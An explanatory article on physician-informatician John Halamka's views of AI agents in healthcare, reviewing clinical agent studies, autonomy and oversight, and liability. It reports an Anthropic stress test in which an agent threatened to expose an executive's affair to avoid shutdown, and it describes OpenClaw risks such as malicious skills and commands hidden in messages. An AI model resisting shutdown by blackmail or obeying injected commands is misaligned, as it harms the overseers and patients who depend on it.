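# John Halamka on AI agents in healthcare and how they should be overseen

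## Who is John Halamka, and what does he mean by an AI agent?

John Halamka is an American emergency physician and specialist in medical computing. Since January 2020 he has led Mayo Clinic Platform, the unit that gives developers and hospitals access to de-identified patient data and tested algorithms. He also chairs the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit he helped found, in which health systems, companies and other bodies write voluntary guidance for AI in medicine. Since 2025 he has written and spoken about AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan steps and carry them out through other software, rather than only answer questions. His remarks on them are short and scattered, and most appear in columns he writes with Paul Cerrato, a research analyst at Mayo Clinic Platform. They draw on his long career of introducing software to doctors and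 nurses.

### A career in hospital software

Halamka worked on AI long before language models. In CXOTalk's *Data and AI Improve Patient Outcomes at the Mayo Clinic* (2024), an interview for business executives, he recalled that as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT in the 1990s, he spent a month on a program that could work out that a giraffe is a mammal from rules he had written by hand. He was later chief information officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for more than 20 years, responsible for all clinical, financial, administrative and academic computing. He also advised the George W. Bush and Obama administrations on health IT and chaired the Healthcare Information Technology Standards Panel, which worked on national standards for health data.

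In KFF's *What AI Can Do — And What It Can’t* (2026), a podcast interview from a health-policy organisation, Halamka described his work on the panel in 2009, when he went from agency to agency asking what electronic records should capture. The Food and Drug Administration wanted doctors to record every implanted device so that it could trace faults and recalls. The Medicare and Medicaid agency wanted data for 40 quality measures. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted reports on infections and other threats to public health. Each request was reasonable, but by his count they came to 140 data elements, which a clinician had to enter in an 11-minute visit while showing empathy and making no mistakes. Halamka called that impossible and blamed it for burnout. He gave no source for the figures, which are best read as an insider's recollection, but his account is plausible because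 only clinicians had to deal with the combined total.

He has judged technology by that total ever since. According to Mayo Clinic News Network's *Advancing AI in healthcare* (2024), he told Mayo's AI summit that just giving a physician a model achieves little, and that its advice has to appear in the normal workflow "without additional effort". He likes ambient listening, software that drafts the record from the conversation between patient and clinician, because it could fill in those same 140 elements and leave the clinician only to correct and sign. But in their most recent column on agents, he and Cerrato warn that hospitals that introduce agents without training could end up with more administrative work.

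Halamka's job is to spread AI, so he is not a detached judge of it. He told KFF that Mayo's chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, had set him a target of touching the lives of 4 billion people by 2030 through algorithms that Mayo has vetted. He has been frank, though, about how slowly AI spreads. In March 2024 he told CXOTalk that Mayo had developed more than 240 algorithms and used about 30 of them in daily clinical practice.

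### Predictive, generative and agentic AI

Halamka sorts AI mainly by how well people can check it. Predictive AI estimates a defined outcome. His example for CXOTalk was a Mayo algorithm that uses a single-lead electrocardiogram, which a smartwatch can record, to estimate the heart's ejection fraction, a measure of how well it pumps. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, measures the same quantity, so a hospital can run both and count the algorithm's mistakes.

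It can also identify which patients the mistakes affect. Mayo found that its tool for predicting death from heart disease works well in patients with a body mass index below 31 and less well above 35, so Mayo tells doctors not to use the tool for anyone above 31. A clinician can follow an instruction like that without knowing anything about the mathematics.

Halamka sees no such yardstick for generative AI, which produces new text or images. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, builds its answer by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it may answer the same question differently each time. He told CXOTalk that a user might get a brilliant reply at 1:41 in the afternoon and nonsense at 1:42. He had made the point most bluntly in an earlier interview with the trade journalist Bill Siwicki. *Generative AI 'not reliable yet,' says Mayo Clinic's John Halamka* quotes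 him as finding the technology not transparent, not consistent and not yet reliable, and as urging care over which uses to choose. The article is undated, but This Week Health's *Today*, a podcast for hospital IT staff, discussed it in an episode from about August 2023, so the remark dates from ChatGPT's first year and describes the models of that time.

Halamka bases much of his argument on a test that he and his colleagues ran on an AI model. They gave it a case published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about a 59-year-old with crushing chest pain, low blood pressure and pain radiating to the left leg. When they asked for the diagnosis, its answer was a heart attack that needed blood thinners at once. When they asked which diagnosis a doctor must not miss, its answer was a dissecting aortic aneurysm, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The second answer was correct, and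 Halamka said the treatment in the first would have killed the patient.

The chest-pain example is a single case with an unnamed model, and it does not quite illustrate the 1:41 problem, in which the same question gets different answers by chance. In the chest-pain case the question changed, and a doctor who asked a colleague those two questions might also get two answers. Halamka tends to treat the two weaknesses as one, but they need different remedies. Repeating a question will expose answers that vary by chance, but it will not help a doctor who never thinks to ask the better question. That second weakness is directly relevant to his first account of what an agent is.

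By May 2026, Halamka was listing agentic AI as a third kind, alongside predictive and generative AI. He told KFF that the three "all have slightly different characters", but he went on to explain only how Mayo vets predictive AI. At the end of the conversation, in an answer about what keeps him up at night, he described agents as AI that people have allowed to take action.

### Two definitions of an agent

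Halamka's first definition comes from *The Growing Power of AI Agents*, a column from about the middle of 2025, in which he and Cerrato suggest thinking of agents as LLMs with "built-in prompt engineering". Prompt engineering means wording a request so that a model answers it well. With an ordinary LLM, they explain, the user has to send follow-up questions to weed out errors and vague generalities, but the best agents do this on their own. In the chest-pain case, such an agent might prompt itself with the question about which diagnosis not to miss before the doctor saw any answer.

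The later definition comes from *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a column from the summer of 2026. Halamka and Cerrato write there that agents are distinguished by acting on the outputs of LLMs. An agent in this sense uses the language model to automate actions and does not replace it.

The change was less sudden than those two sentences suggest, because the earlier definitions already included taking action. The 2025 column opens with a definition from an unnamed "popular source", which describes autonomous systems that make decisions and perform tasks without human intervention. At about the same time, in *Beware the Dark Side of the Moon*, Cerrato and Halamka described an agent in their own words as able to make decisions and take action for its users. By 2026, action had become the defining feature. In *Can Healthcare Providers “Claw” Their Way Out of Their Administrative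 Burdens?*, a column from early that year on the open-source agent OpenClaw, Halamka and Cerrato call an agent an LLM "on steroids" and explain that a chatbot leaves the user to act on its information or ignore it, while an agent acts on the results itself.

To see what the later definition adds, suppose a clinic nurse types that Mrs Lee missed her echocardiogram and needs a new appointment for it before she sees the cardiologist on the 14th.

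A chatbot replies with advice, perhaps a checklist and a draft letter, and the nurse does the rest. An agent in the 2025 sense, one that only prompts itself, might check and redraft that letter several times and produce a better one, but the nurse still has to send it.

An agent in the 2026 sense is connected to the clinic's software. It gives its language model the request and a list of the programs it may use. The model writes a command to look up the original order in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores the clinic's patient records and orders. The agent runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes a command to search the ultrasound schedule. The loop continues until the agent has booked a slot and messaged Mrs Lee.

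Suppose the model misreads the date. The nurse may catch the mistake in the chatbot's letter before posting it, but the agent's mistake is already in the schedule and on Mrs Lee's phone. Halamka and Cerrato write in the 2026 column that agents can magnify the faults of LLMs because they turn LLM outputs into actions. These faults include hallucinations, which are false statements that a generative model presents as fact. Checking is also harder, because someone has to look at what the agent did in the schedule and the record as well as what the model wrote.

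*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses a fuller definition that includes planning, memory and the use of outside tools, and contrasts agents with systems that generate an answer in a single pass. Halamka's first definition covers some of the multi-step reasoning, and his second covers the tools. Neither mentions memory, which matters in medicine because an agent that carries information from one encounter to the next can also carry an error. The 2026 column also quotes Bernardo Collaco and colleagues, who reserve the term "agentic AI" for the agents with the most independence. Halamka and Cerrato use "agentic AI" and "AI agents" interchangeably.

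### The first column and its research tools

The examples in the 2025 column fit its definition, since both are tools for scientists and neither treats patients. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), proposes research hypotheses. One agent generates ideas, and others criticise, rank and improve them, judge how closely they are related, and review the whole process. The ideas compete in a tournament, and the results inform the next round. Halamka and Cerrato mistakenly describe the tournament as a contest between machine-learning models, though they correctly say a paragraph later that the system debates and develops hypotheses.

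Their other example is Biomni, which computer scientists at Stanford, Princeton and the University of California, San Francisco built to carry out biomedical research tasks. It combines a language model with published protocols and databases from 25 fields, and it writes and runs its own code. The column repeats the developers' reports that Biomni had drawn new insights from wearable-sensor data, analysed large sets of raw biological data and drafted laboratory protocols.

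The evidence for Biomni as a research tool has since grown stronger. *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of the team's paper in *Science*, reports that Biomni was tested on more than 400 research tasks and reached expert-level accuracy on benchmarks in minutes instead of hours. In the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026), Jure Leskovec of Stanford hopes that it will bring expertise to laboratories far from the few places where specialists cluster.

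In 2025 Halamka and Cerrato had less evidence to draw on. They opened their column by asking whether agents would benefit patients and do no harm, but evidence from tools that suggest hypotheses and analyse laboratory data could not settle that question. They wrote that agents offered benefits but risked misdirection, and described themselves as "cautiously optimistic" based on the evidence to date.

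### What he has said, and when

No remark by Halamka on agents is known from 2024, though he spoke often that year about predictive and generative AI. Besides the CXOTalk interview in March, he gave a talk at that year's HIMSS health-IT conference, which Mayo Clinic Platform's *John Halamka on the risks and benefits of clinical LLMs* summarises as a mixture of enormous potential and dangers to patients. Health Data Management's *AI unleashed* (2024) quotes him calling it a "Prometheus moment" for medicine. HealthLeaders' *Using AI to personalize healthcare and improve patient safety* (2024) noted that he and Cerrato were writing in November about how few healthcare AI products had reached working use. *Mayo Clinic’s John Halamka* (Southwick, 2025) reported that he again spoke about AI in general at the ViVE digital-health conference in February 2025.

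The record on agents starts a few months later. Two items cover AI more broadly but are relevant to how far a system should act alone: a podcast, healthsystemCIO's *Mayo’s Halamka Advises Matching Degree of AI Autonomy to Workflow Risk Profile* (2025), and a column on supervision by Halamka and Cerrato, *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?* The columns are undated, so "By" in the table below marks the day by which a column was online, and the last two are listed in the same order as on Mayo Clinic Platform's website.

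| Date | Source | What it says, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About June or July 2025 | Halamka and Cerrato, first column on agents | Cautious optimism, from developers' accounts of two research tools |
| By 12 July 2025 | Cerrato and Halamka | Caution, especially when developers build models into agents; cites a stress test of 16 models by the AI company Anthropic |
| 23 October 2025 | healthsystemCIO, podcast | AI in general: match the degree of autonomy to the risk of the workflow |
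| By 26 March 2026 | Halamka and Cerrato, on OpenClaw | Labour-saving features and serious security risks; cites a review of 20 studies, reports from UK hospitals and warnings from security experts |
| 5 May 2026 | KFF, interview | An intruder who takes over an agent could shut down a company in seconds; cites talks with security chiefs at large cloud companies |
| By 29 June 2026 | Halamka and Cerrato, on oversight | AI in general: Mayo requires human review of complex AI in urgent or critical care; cites individual cases and Mayo's own approval process |
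| July or early August 2026 | Halamka and Cerrato, latest column on agents | Benefits so far seem to outweigh the disadvantages; cites studies of clinical agents and projects at Mayo |

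## What does he expect agents to do for patients and staff, and how strong is the evidence?

### The argument from need

At the ViVE conference in February 2025, Halamka argued that "We have to use AI" because there will be too few caregivers, according to Southwick. He said people in most industrial countries are having few children and living longer without staying healthy for longer.

He gave KFF a fuller version in May 2026. He said people in these countries live into their 80s but stay healthy only into their 60s, so they need more care for about 20 years. He put birth rates in Japan and South Korea at 0.6 or 0.7, which is about right for South Korea but too low for Japan. He does not expect medical and nursing schools to produce enough graduates over the next 20 years to close the gap.

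This is an argument for AI in general, and the examples he gave KFF are not agents. One is an ultrasound device that, he said, lets someone with a couple of hours' training record an echocardiogram as good as a veteran's. Another is Mayo's electrocardiogram software, which helps primary care clinicians decide whom to send to a cardiologist. Both let less specialised workers do more, which helps during a staff shortage. An agent would have to do the same, and it won't if checking its work takes as long as doing it.

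The shortage also affects how good a system has to be. Halamka asked the ViVE audience whether people who can't reach a doctor would rather have an imperfect algorithm or nothing. It is fair to compare the algorithm with no care at all for those people, but a well-staffed hospital should compare it with the care its patients already get.

### Relief from paperwork

Halamka treats ambient documentation as an example of a risk worth taking. He said at ViVE that a system in use at Mayo in Arizona and Florida did all the nursing charting without the nurse touching a keyboard. He called it imperfect but low-risk, because a person looks at everything before signing it. By May 2026 he was more cautious, and told KFF that having nurses work a shift without a keyboard was the goal of Mayo's chief nursing officer. He estimated that nurses spend about half their day at a keyboard and spoke of cutting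 that to 5%, but he cited no measurements.

This software writes a draft that enters the record only when the nurse signs it, so it is not yet fully an agent. An agent that heard a patient complain of worsening pain might page the doctor or request a drug itself. The safety that Halamka praises comes from the nurse's signature, which an agent could skip.

MedCity News' *Inside Healthcare’s Hottest New AI Category* reported in March 2025 that Mayo Clinic was piloting Joy, a telephone agent for office work from the start-up VoiceCare AI. Joy calls an insurer to check whether it has authorised a treatment, requests authorisation if it has not, calls again for the approval number and sends Mayo a summary. The company's chief executive, Parag Jhaveri, said it usually charges $4.02 to $4.49 an hour, or $4.99 to $5.99 for each successful outcome.

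Those prices are low, but no results from the pilot appear to be public. A hospital would need to know how many calls succeed and how many its staff have to repeat. Halamka told KFF in May 2026 that he couldn't think of any AI at Mayo that runs without a human nearby, except perhaps something that orders supplies. If Joy is still in use, people presumably supervise its calls.

In their column on OpenClaw, Halamka and Cerrato say agents can also move information between record systems, messaging apps and web portals that do not easily exchange data. They quote an unnamed source on a lung-cancer service at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, where OpenClaw agents reportedly coordinate data between screening software and a biopsy robot. The source says the system replaced weeks of invasive tests with one procedure. Even if that is right, much of the improvement would be due to the screening software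 and the robot.

Anjali Bhagra, Mayo's medical director for automation, told Becker's Hospital Review's *2025 is becoming the year of AI agents in healthcare* (2025) that the clinic would spend the rest of that year building agents into clinical and operational work. Halamka and Cerrato reported that by the summer of 2026 an Enhanced Triage Agent for patient safety was in production and a Pattern Discovery Agent was nearly finished. A related proof of concept aims to give nurses a single, constantly updated score for each inpatient's risk of harms such as falls, infections, pressure injuries and medication problems. Halamka and Cerrato give no results for any of these projects and do not explain what the triage agent may do on its own.

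### Three clinical agents

The same column relies mainly on published studies of three other systems, which differed greatly in what they could do and how researchers tested them.

MedEduChat explains prostate cancer to patients by drawing on their own records. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2025) tested it with 15 Mayo patients in *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o and search functions to fetch a patient's diagnosis, treatment details and clinical notes, and answered questions in plain English. It only read the record, and the researchers barred it from giving treatment advice. Each patient used it once, for 20 to 30 minutes, while a researcher watched the screen and could step in.

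The patients gave it 83.7 out of 100 for usability. Their average score for confidence in managing their health rose from 9.9 to 13.9 on a scale with a maximum of 16. Three clinicians graded 85 of its answers on a scale of 1 to 3, and the averages were 2.9 for correctness, 2.7 for safety and 2.3 for personalisation.

The study had no comparison group, so a good leaflet might have worked as well. Confidence is also a weak measure of benefit, since it can rise in a patient who has misunderstood. The participants averaged 75 years old, all had university degrees and all but one were White. One said the information could leave him "an emotional wreck". Halamka and Cerrato quote the two patient scores but not the number of patients, which makes the evidence from a small usability study look stronger than it is.

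MIRA had far more freedom, but only inside a simulation. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) gave it 574 past emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital where Halamka used to run computing. A second language model played the patient and answered only from the documented history. MIRA questioned the patient and could order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and arrange admission. The researchers built a separate record system for the experiment, although Halamka and Cerrato describe MIRA as integrated with a hospital's EHR.

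Physicians worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 87.8% of them, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a second group of mixed seniority. A physician reviewed 468 of the prescriptions MIRA wrote, covering 56 patients, and found no serious drug interactions or allergy conflicts. The most common error was the wrong route of administration, which occurred in 3% of prescriptions.

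The test may have favoured MIRA. It requested about 51% of the blood tests that the hospital had run, while the board-certified physicians requested only 28%. The simulated system listed each blood test separately instead of offering the panels that doctors usually order, and picking tests one by one is more tedious for a person than for software. Every case also involved one of eight diseases, and the researchers had removed cases whose records lacked information essential to the diagnosis. The result is good evidence that an agent can work through a well-documented case from history to admission, but weaker evidence about ordinary emergency care, where the patient could have any condition and much of the history may be missing.

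AMIE, a research system from Google, manages an illness over several visits. One of its two agents chats with the patient and replies within seconds. The other takes up to a minute to search clinical guidelines, draft four management plans and merge them into one. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Actors played the patients over text chat, and specialists rated the plans without knowing who had written them.

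The specialists judged AMIE's overall plan after the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the physicians. They found its treatment recommendations precise enough in 96%, compared with 62%. Halamka and Cerrato call AMIE "just as effective" as the physicians, which understates those scores. But the cases followed British guidelines and the physicians practised in Canada and India, although they could consult the guidelines. AMIE also only wrote plans and placed no orders, and Liévin and colleagues say it is not ready for clinical care.

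The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* pointed out that both systems ran on language models that were already outdated when the studies appeared. The scores may therefore understate what agents can do now. They may also overstate how much the agent design contributes. Liévin and colleagues found that a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did little or no better in simulated consultations with AMIE's framework than without it.

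Halamka and Cerrato conclude that agents can improve diagnostic accuracy and make clinical work more efficient. MIRA and AMIE support the claim about accuracy, at least in simulation. None of the three studies was designed to measure how much staff time an agent saves, although the workforce argument depends on those savings.

### Gains over a language model, and over doctors

The OpenClaw column cites *AI Agents in Clinical Medicine*, a review from the Mount Sinai health system in New York that covers 20 studies published by August 2025. In all of them, the agent was more accurate than the language model it was built on, and single agents with tools gained a median of 53 percentage points in accuracy. These figures don't show how agents or models compare with clinicians. Several of the studies used synthetic data.

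Halamka and Cerrato single out a medication calculation tool that improved performance by about 59% over GPT-4o. The number probably comes from an experiment by Goodell and colleagues, described in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* They gave agents purpose-built calculators for clinical formulas, and the share of wrong answers from GPT-based agents fell from 64% to 4.8%, a drop of 59.2 percentage points.

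The gain is large because the agent passes calculations to software that computes them exactly, while a language model can make mistakes when it does arithmetic by predicting words. A hospital can check a calculator separately, which makes this one of the more dependable uses of an agent. The model still has to choose the right formula and enter the right numbers. Beyond calculation, the evidence on medicines is thinner. *Empowering rural physicians through an AI-assisted intervention for deprescribing in older adults*, a trial protocol from October 2026, describes most studies of language models and agents in medication management as small and exploratory, or as retrospective.

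When researchers compare AI with doctors, much depends on what the doctors are allowed to use. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests, solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 doctors in the comparison solved 19.9%, but they worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

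Mayo has a stake in this line of work. Microsoft and Mayo are developing a healthcare model that draws on Mayo's expertise and clinical data, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. The same document describes the MAI-DxO results as coming from research settings.

### From simulation to patients

Halamka and Cerrato acknowledge that most studies of agents have not involved actual patients, and surveys of the field support this. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* covers 43 systems, which researchers had tested mostly in simulations or laboratories. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, from November 2026, draws on 58 sources, only 12 of which evaluate agents in the strict sense. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) looks at medical AI more widely and cites a review of more than 500 studies, 5% of which used real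 patient data. A study can use such data without treating patients, as MIRA did by taking its cases from real records.

Simulation is still common in the newest work. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a November follow-up to MIRA, uses 546 past admissions to the same Boston hospital. Its agent follows fixed rules, such as ordering a test once the estimated probability reaches 0.5, so that a reviewer can trace each decision. *MedUIGym* (2026) offers 15,739 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, which agents operate with a mouse and keyboard. The twelve models tested still had difficulty with tasks that combined reading the chart, deciding on treatment and documenting it, which is much of the work a clinician would want to hand over.

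AMIE, one of the column's examples, had by then been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it interview 100 people up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic. A physician watched every chat, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

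AMIE also wrote management plans, which the researchers kept from both patients and doctors. Blinded raters found no significant difference between those plans and the doctors' in appropriateness or safety, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of receiving AMIE's summary and then seeing the patient. The study had no control group and excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. It supports the modest claim that AMIE can take a history safely while a physician watches.

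Controlled trials are beginning to appear. Clinical Trials Arena reports encouraging results from a trial with 66 physicians in two San Diego emergency departments, where a "sepsis care agent" gave doctors near-real-time recommendations. Basu (2026) still judged evidence from live care to be scarce in August, when commenting on a randomised trial of a chatbot that eases the move from primary to specialist care.

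The largest of these trials involved the kind of clinician Halamka most wants AI to help. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with three years' training provide much of the care. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. The model took no action itself, so the trial tested decision support rather than an agent. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) announced the results on 26 June.

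Officers with the model wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly fare better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, against 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the model did not free officers to see more people.

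Part of the explanation may be that the officers rarely followed the advice in full. They did so in fewer than 20% of cases, although experts who reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate. An agent that carried out its own recommendations would not leave good advice unused, but it would also carry out the 4% that the experts judged unsafe or inappropriate, unless someone stopped it.

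## How much autonomy would he allow, and who answers for mistakes?

Halamka would give an AI system more freedom where its mistakes do little harm, and he holds clinicians responsible for what they do with it. Both positions depend on people noticing the system's errors in time to correct them.

### How errors spread

An agent turns its language model's errors into actions. In their summer 2026 column, Halamka and Cerrato also warn that when an agent strings together the outputs of several models, the errors can compound and people find it harder to work out what went wrong.

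The column has no figures for this effect, but suppose a clinic's agent takes ten steps to rebook Mrs Lee's missed echocardiogram and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the result of one step doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance that all ten go right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so almost one booking in five would contain a mistake.

Real steps are rarely independent. A model that misreads an unusual date format will probably misread it every time, so its errors will cluster in fewer bookings. If all ten steps always succeeded or failed together, 98% of bookings would be right. Errors can also be hard to trace. An agent that picks the wrong date at step two may carry out the remaining eight steps correctly, and its log will then show a normal booking, but for the wrong day.

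A check halfway through helps if the checker is careful. The first five steps all go right about 90% of the time. If a nurse then finds and fixes every mistake, only the last five steps can spoil the booking, and the success rate rises from 82% to 90%. If the nurse catches half the mistakes, the rate rises only to 86%. The check must also come before any action that nobody can undo, such as giving a drug.

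Halamka and Cerrato doubt that people will check AI output carefully. They warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and scrutinise it less. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that this bias is a particular problem under time pressure or a heavy workload. It adds that hospitals often introduce AI to save mental effort, and that clinicians may save that effort only by reviewing the output less carefully.

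In their 2025 column *The Emperor's New Clothes*, Cerrato and Halamka had already asked whether chatbots were making clinicians lazy. They cited a survey of more than 600 people by Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School, who found weaker critical thinking among those aged 17 to 25. The survey cannot show that AI caused the difference. The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial had the opposite problem and seldom followed a model's advice in full, so a hospital cannot know in advance whether its staff will trust AI too much or too little.

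The 2026 column's last warning is about hospital workflows, in which many steps depend on one another. A clerk who books scans may also notice that a patient needs an interpreter. If an agent takes over the booking and nobody else checks for this, staff will discover the problem on the day of the scan and have to start again.

In a column a year earlier, Cerrato and Halamka had described an Anthropic stress test that put models from several developers to work as agents in invented situations. In one, an executive tried to shut down an agent that controlled a company email account, and the agent threatened to expose the executive's affair. The column also quotes Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, who objected to ascribing intent to a model that was repeating behaviour from the novels and blogs in its training data. An invented scenario cannot show how often an agent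 would do this in a hospital. But even if Shah is right about intent, the agent is no safer, because its access to email let it send the threat, which a chatbot without that access could not have done.

### Matching autonomy to risk

Halamka "advises matching degree of AI autonomy to workflow risk profile", according to the headline of his healthsystemCIO interview of 23 October 2025. The headline doesn't include how he would measure autonomy or risk, but he explained the risk part to KFF in May 2026. He ranks an algorithm by the harm it would do if it were wrong, which he calls qualification.

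Halamka gave the example of an algorithm that tells a person to eat more vegetables and walk 10,000 steps a day. If it is wrong, the likely harm is about zero. His other example injects insulin automatically, and an error could put the patient in a coma from low blood sugar. Mayo sorts every algorithm into one of six risk ranks on this basis. Halamka did not define the ranks or say how much supervision each requires, so his rule remains vague about autonomy.

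His examples come from the two ends of the scale, and many agents would fall between them. Postponing an echocardiogram by three weeks is harmless for most patients but dangerous for one whose heart is failing. The harm also depends on how soon somebody notices the error, as *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out about an agent that requests authorisation from insurers. If no clinician reviews the individual case, an error reaches an outside system before anyone looks at it. Office agents like the one Mayo piloted may therefore deserve a higher rank than their clerical work suggests.

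Others have tried to answer both questions. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*, a conference report from July 2026, describes work by Hatim Abdulhussein, who leads an NHS innovation body in south-east England. His team pairs a framework for autonomy with twelve dimensions of risk, including how far an agent can reach, how long it keeps running and what data it can access. Abdulhussein still wants every agent to have a human partner.

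At Mayo, every clinical AI application needs approval before staff may use it. In their June 2026 column on oversight, Halamka and Cerrato write that an executive-led process had reviewed more than 100 applications that year, or about four a week. Reviewers consider the tool's complexity, where staff will use it, how well and safely it performs, how it fits the workflow, what training users need, how it protects privacy and security, and who will look after it over its lifetime. Halamka told KFF that approval takes a week or two.

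Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic’s more than 500 AI models* adds that many models first go through a research protocol and the board that reviews the safety of Mayo's clinical trials. A team under Micky Tripathi, the chief AI implementation officer, then helps decide whether the evidence is strong enough, who will own the model and how Mayo will monitor it. Halamka and Cerrato call the process an early success, but they do not report how many applications Mayo turned down or whether patients did better.

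Mayo's process prohibits complex AI tools that could affect urgent or critical decisions unless qualified clinicians review the output and make the decision themselves. This is the clearest limit on autonomy in anything Halamka has published, and it would rule out an agent that started emergency treatment by itself. But it relies on human review under haste and pressure, when AHRQ expects people to review least carefully. It also leaves open what a complex tool may do by itself in a routine clinic.

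### What "nearby" leaves open

Halamka's remark that almost no AI at Mayo runs "without a human nearby" sounds like a broader limit. The agents Mayo reports using do not clearly contradict it. Mayo had its patient-safety triage agent in production by the summer, but it may have gone into production after the May interview, and nurses may review everything it does. The telephone agent is harder to reconcile with the remark, because it speaks for the hospital during the call. An employee could listen in or read the summary afterwards, and either might count as being nearby.

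Designers of such systems distinguish between those two arrangements. With a human in the loop, the nurse approves Mrs Lee's new appointment before the agent books it. With a human on the loop, the agent books it alone while someone monitors the system or reads its logs later. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares that monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. "Nearby" could mean either arrangement, and it leaves open how many agents one person may watch and whether that person can stop an action once it has begun.

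Halamka has used the word more strictly. In his remarks on nursing documentation, which Southwick reported, the human nearby was the person who checks and signs each record. In the KFF interview, he contrasted AI that "takes an action" with AI that serves as a smart consultant, for example by asking a radiologist to recheck a possible fracture. The consultant description fits Mayo's imaging tools well, but not an agent, which he later defined as a system that acts.

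### Hijacked agents and OpenClaw

Halamka described to KFF an intruder who takes over an agent and shuts down a company in seconds. Human review offers little protection against this because nobody can react that fast, so a hospital has to limit in advance what the agent can do. An agent that can only search the ultrasound schedule and book a slot cannot switch off the network, even if an intruder controls the agent. Halamka called for great care over security but did not propose specific limits.

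His example was OpenClaw, a free agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. He told KFF that it has "no security of any kind" and asked what would happen if an intruder controlled the locks, lights and heating it runs in someone's home.

Halamka and Cerrato explain in their column on OpenClaw that the software can run commands and scripts on its host computer, so a careless set-up could seriously harm a hospital's network. Users can also add "skills" written by other people, which may contain malicious instructions. The software has already leaked passwords and access keys. They quote the network company Cisco, which called OpenClaw "a security nightmare" and pointed out that attackers can reach it through messaging apps. An attacker could hide a command in a message to the clinic, and the agent might obey it as if it came from the staff.

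"No security of any kind" is a stronger claim than the column makes. The column attributes much of the danger to careless configuration and malicious skills, and it mentions NemoClaw, software from the chip company Nvidia that adds security and privacy features.

Qualification, at least as Halamka described it to KFF, does not account for hijacking. It ranks an algorithm by what happens if the algorithm is wrong, so an agent that sorts email would rank near the bottom. But if that agent can run commands on the hospital's computers, an intruder could do far more damage with it than it would do by mistake. A hospital therefore has to rank an agent by its permissions as well as its purpose.

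The column's unnamed source lists two English hospital trusts as users of OpenClaw, but NHS documents do not support this. In a reply to a freedom of information request on 10 February 2026, East Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust (2026) said the AI it used was Copilot, and only for administrative support. The column was online about six weeks later.

The other trust, Guy's and St Thomas' (2026), announced its lung-cancer pilot on 27 January. It said that software from Optellum picks out suspicious lumps on scans and that doctors then use a robotic device called Ion to take a tissue sample. NHS England's *NHS launches trailblazing AI and robot pilot to spot lung cancer sooner* (2026) lists the same two products and adds that expert teams review the sample. OpenClaw took its present name three days after the trust's announcement, but neither account mentions an agent under any name.

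The source was also premature in reporting that weeks of tests had already been replaced. Wes Streeting, then the health secretary, had used almost the same words to describe what he hoped the pilot would do, and NHS England wrote that findings on waiting times would come only when the pilot was complete. The available evidence therefore does not support the claim about OpenClaw, and the claim gives no reason to think that hospitals have found the software safe.

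### Who is responsible

Halamka and Cerrato write in an August 2026 column, *Can We Find an Ethical Approach to AI’s Future?*, that responsibility for what a clinician decides and does rests in the end with the clinician, and that this is as true of AI that supports clinical decisions as of a tongue depressor.

That rule is reasonable for a tool that only advises, but an agent, unlike a tongue depressor, can act on its own. If an agent cancels a scan overnight, no clinician has made or carried out that decision. The doctor who ordered the scan, the manager who switched the agent on and the company that built it could all blame one another.

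James Hennessy, a health-industry lawyer quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), said there were too few court decisions to predict who would be liable when an agent harms a patient. Doctors still answer to state licensing boards. Basile Njei of Yale told the magazine that the human should go beyond being in the loop and be an "orchestrator" who understands the agents' work before making a decision. That would give clinicians the control they need to take responsibility, but it would also take up their time.

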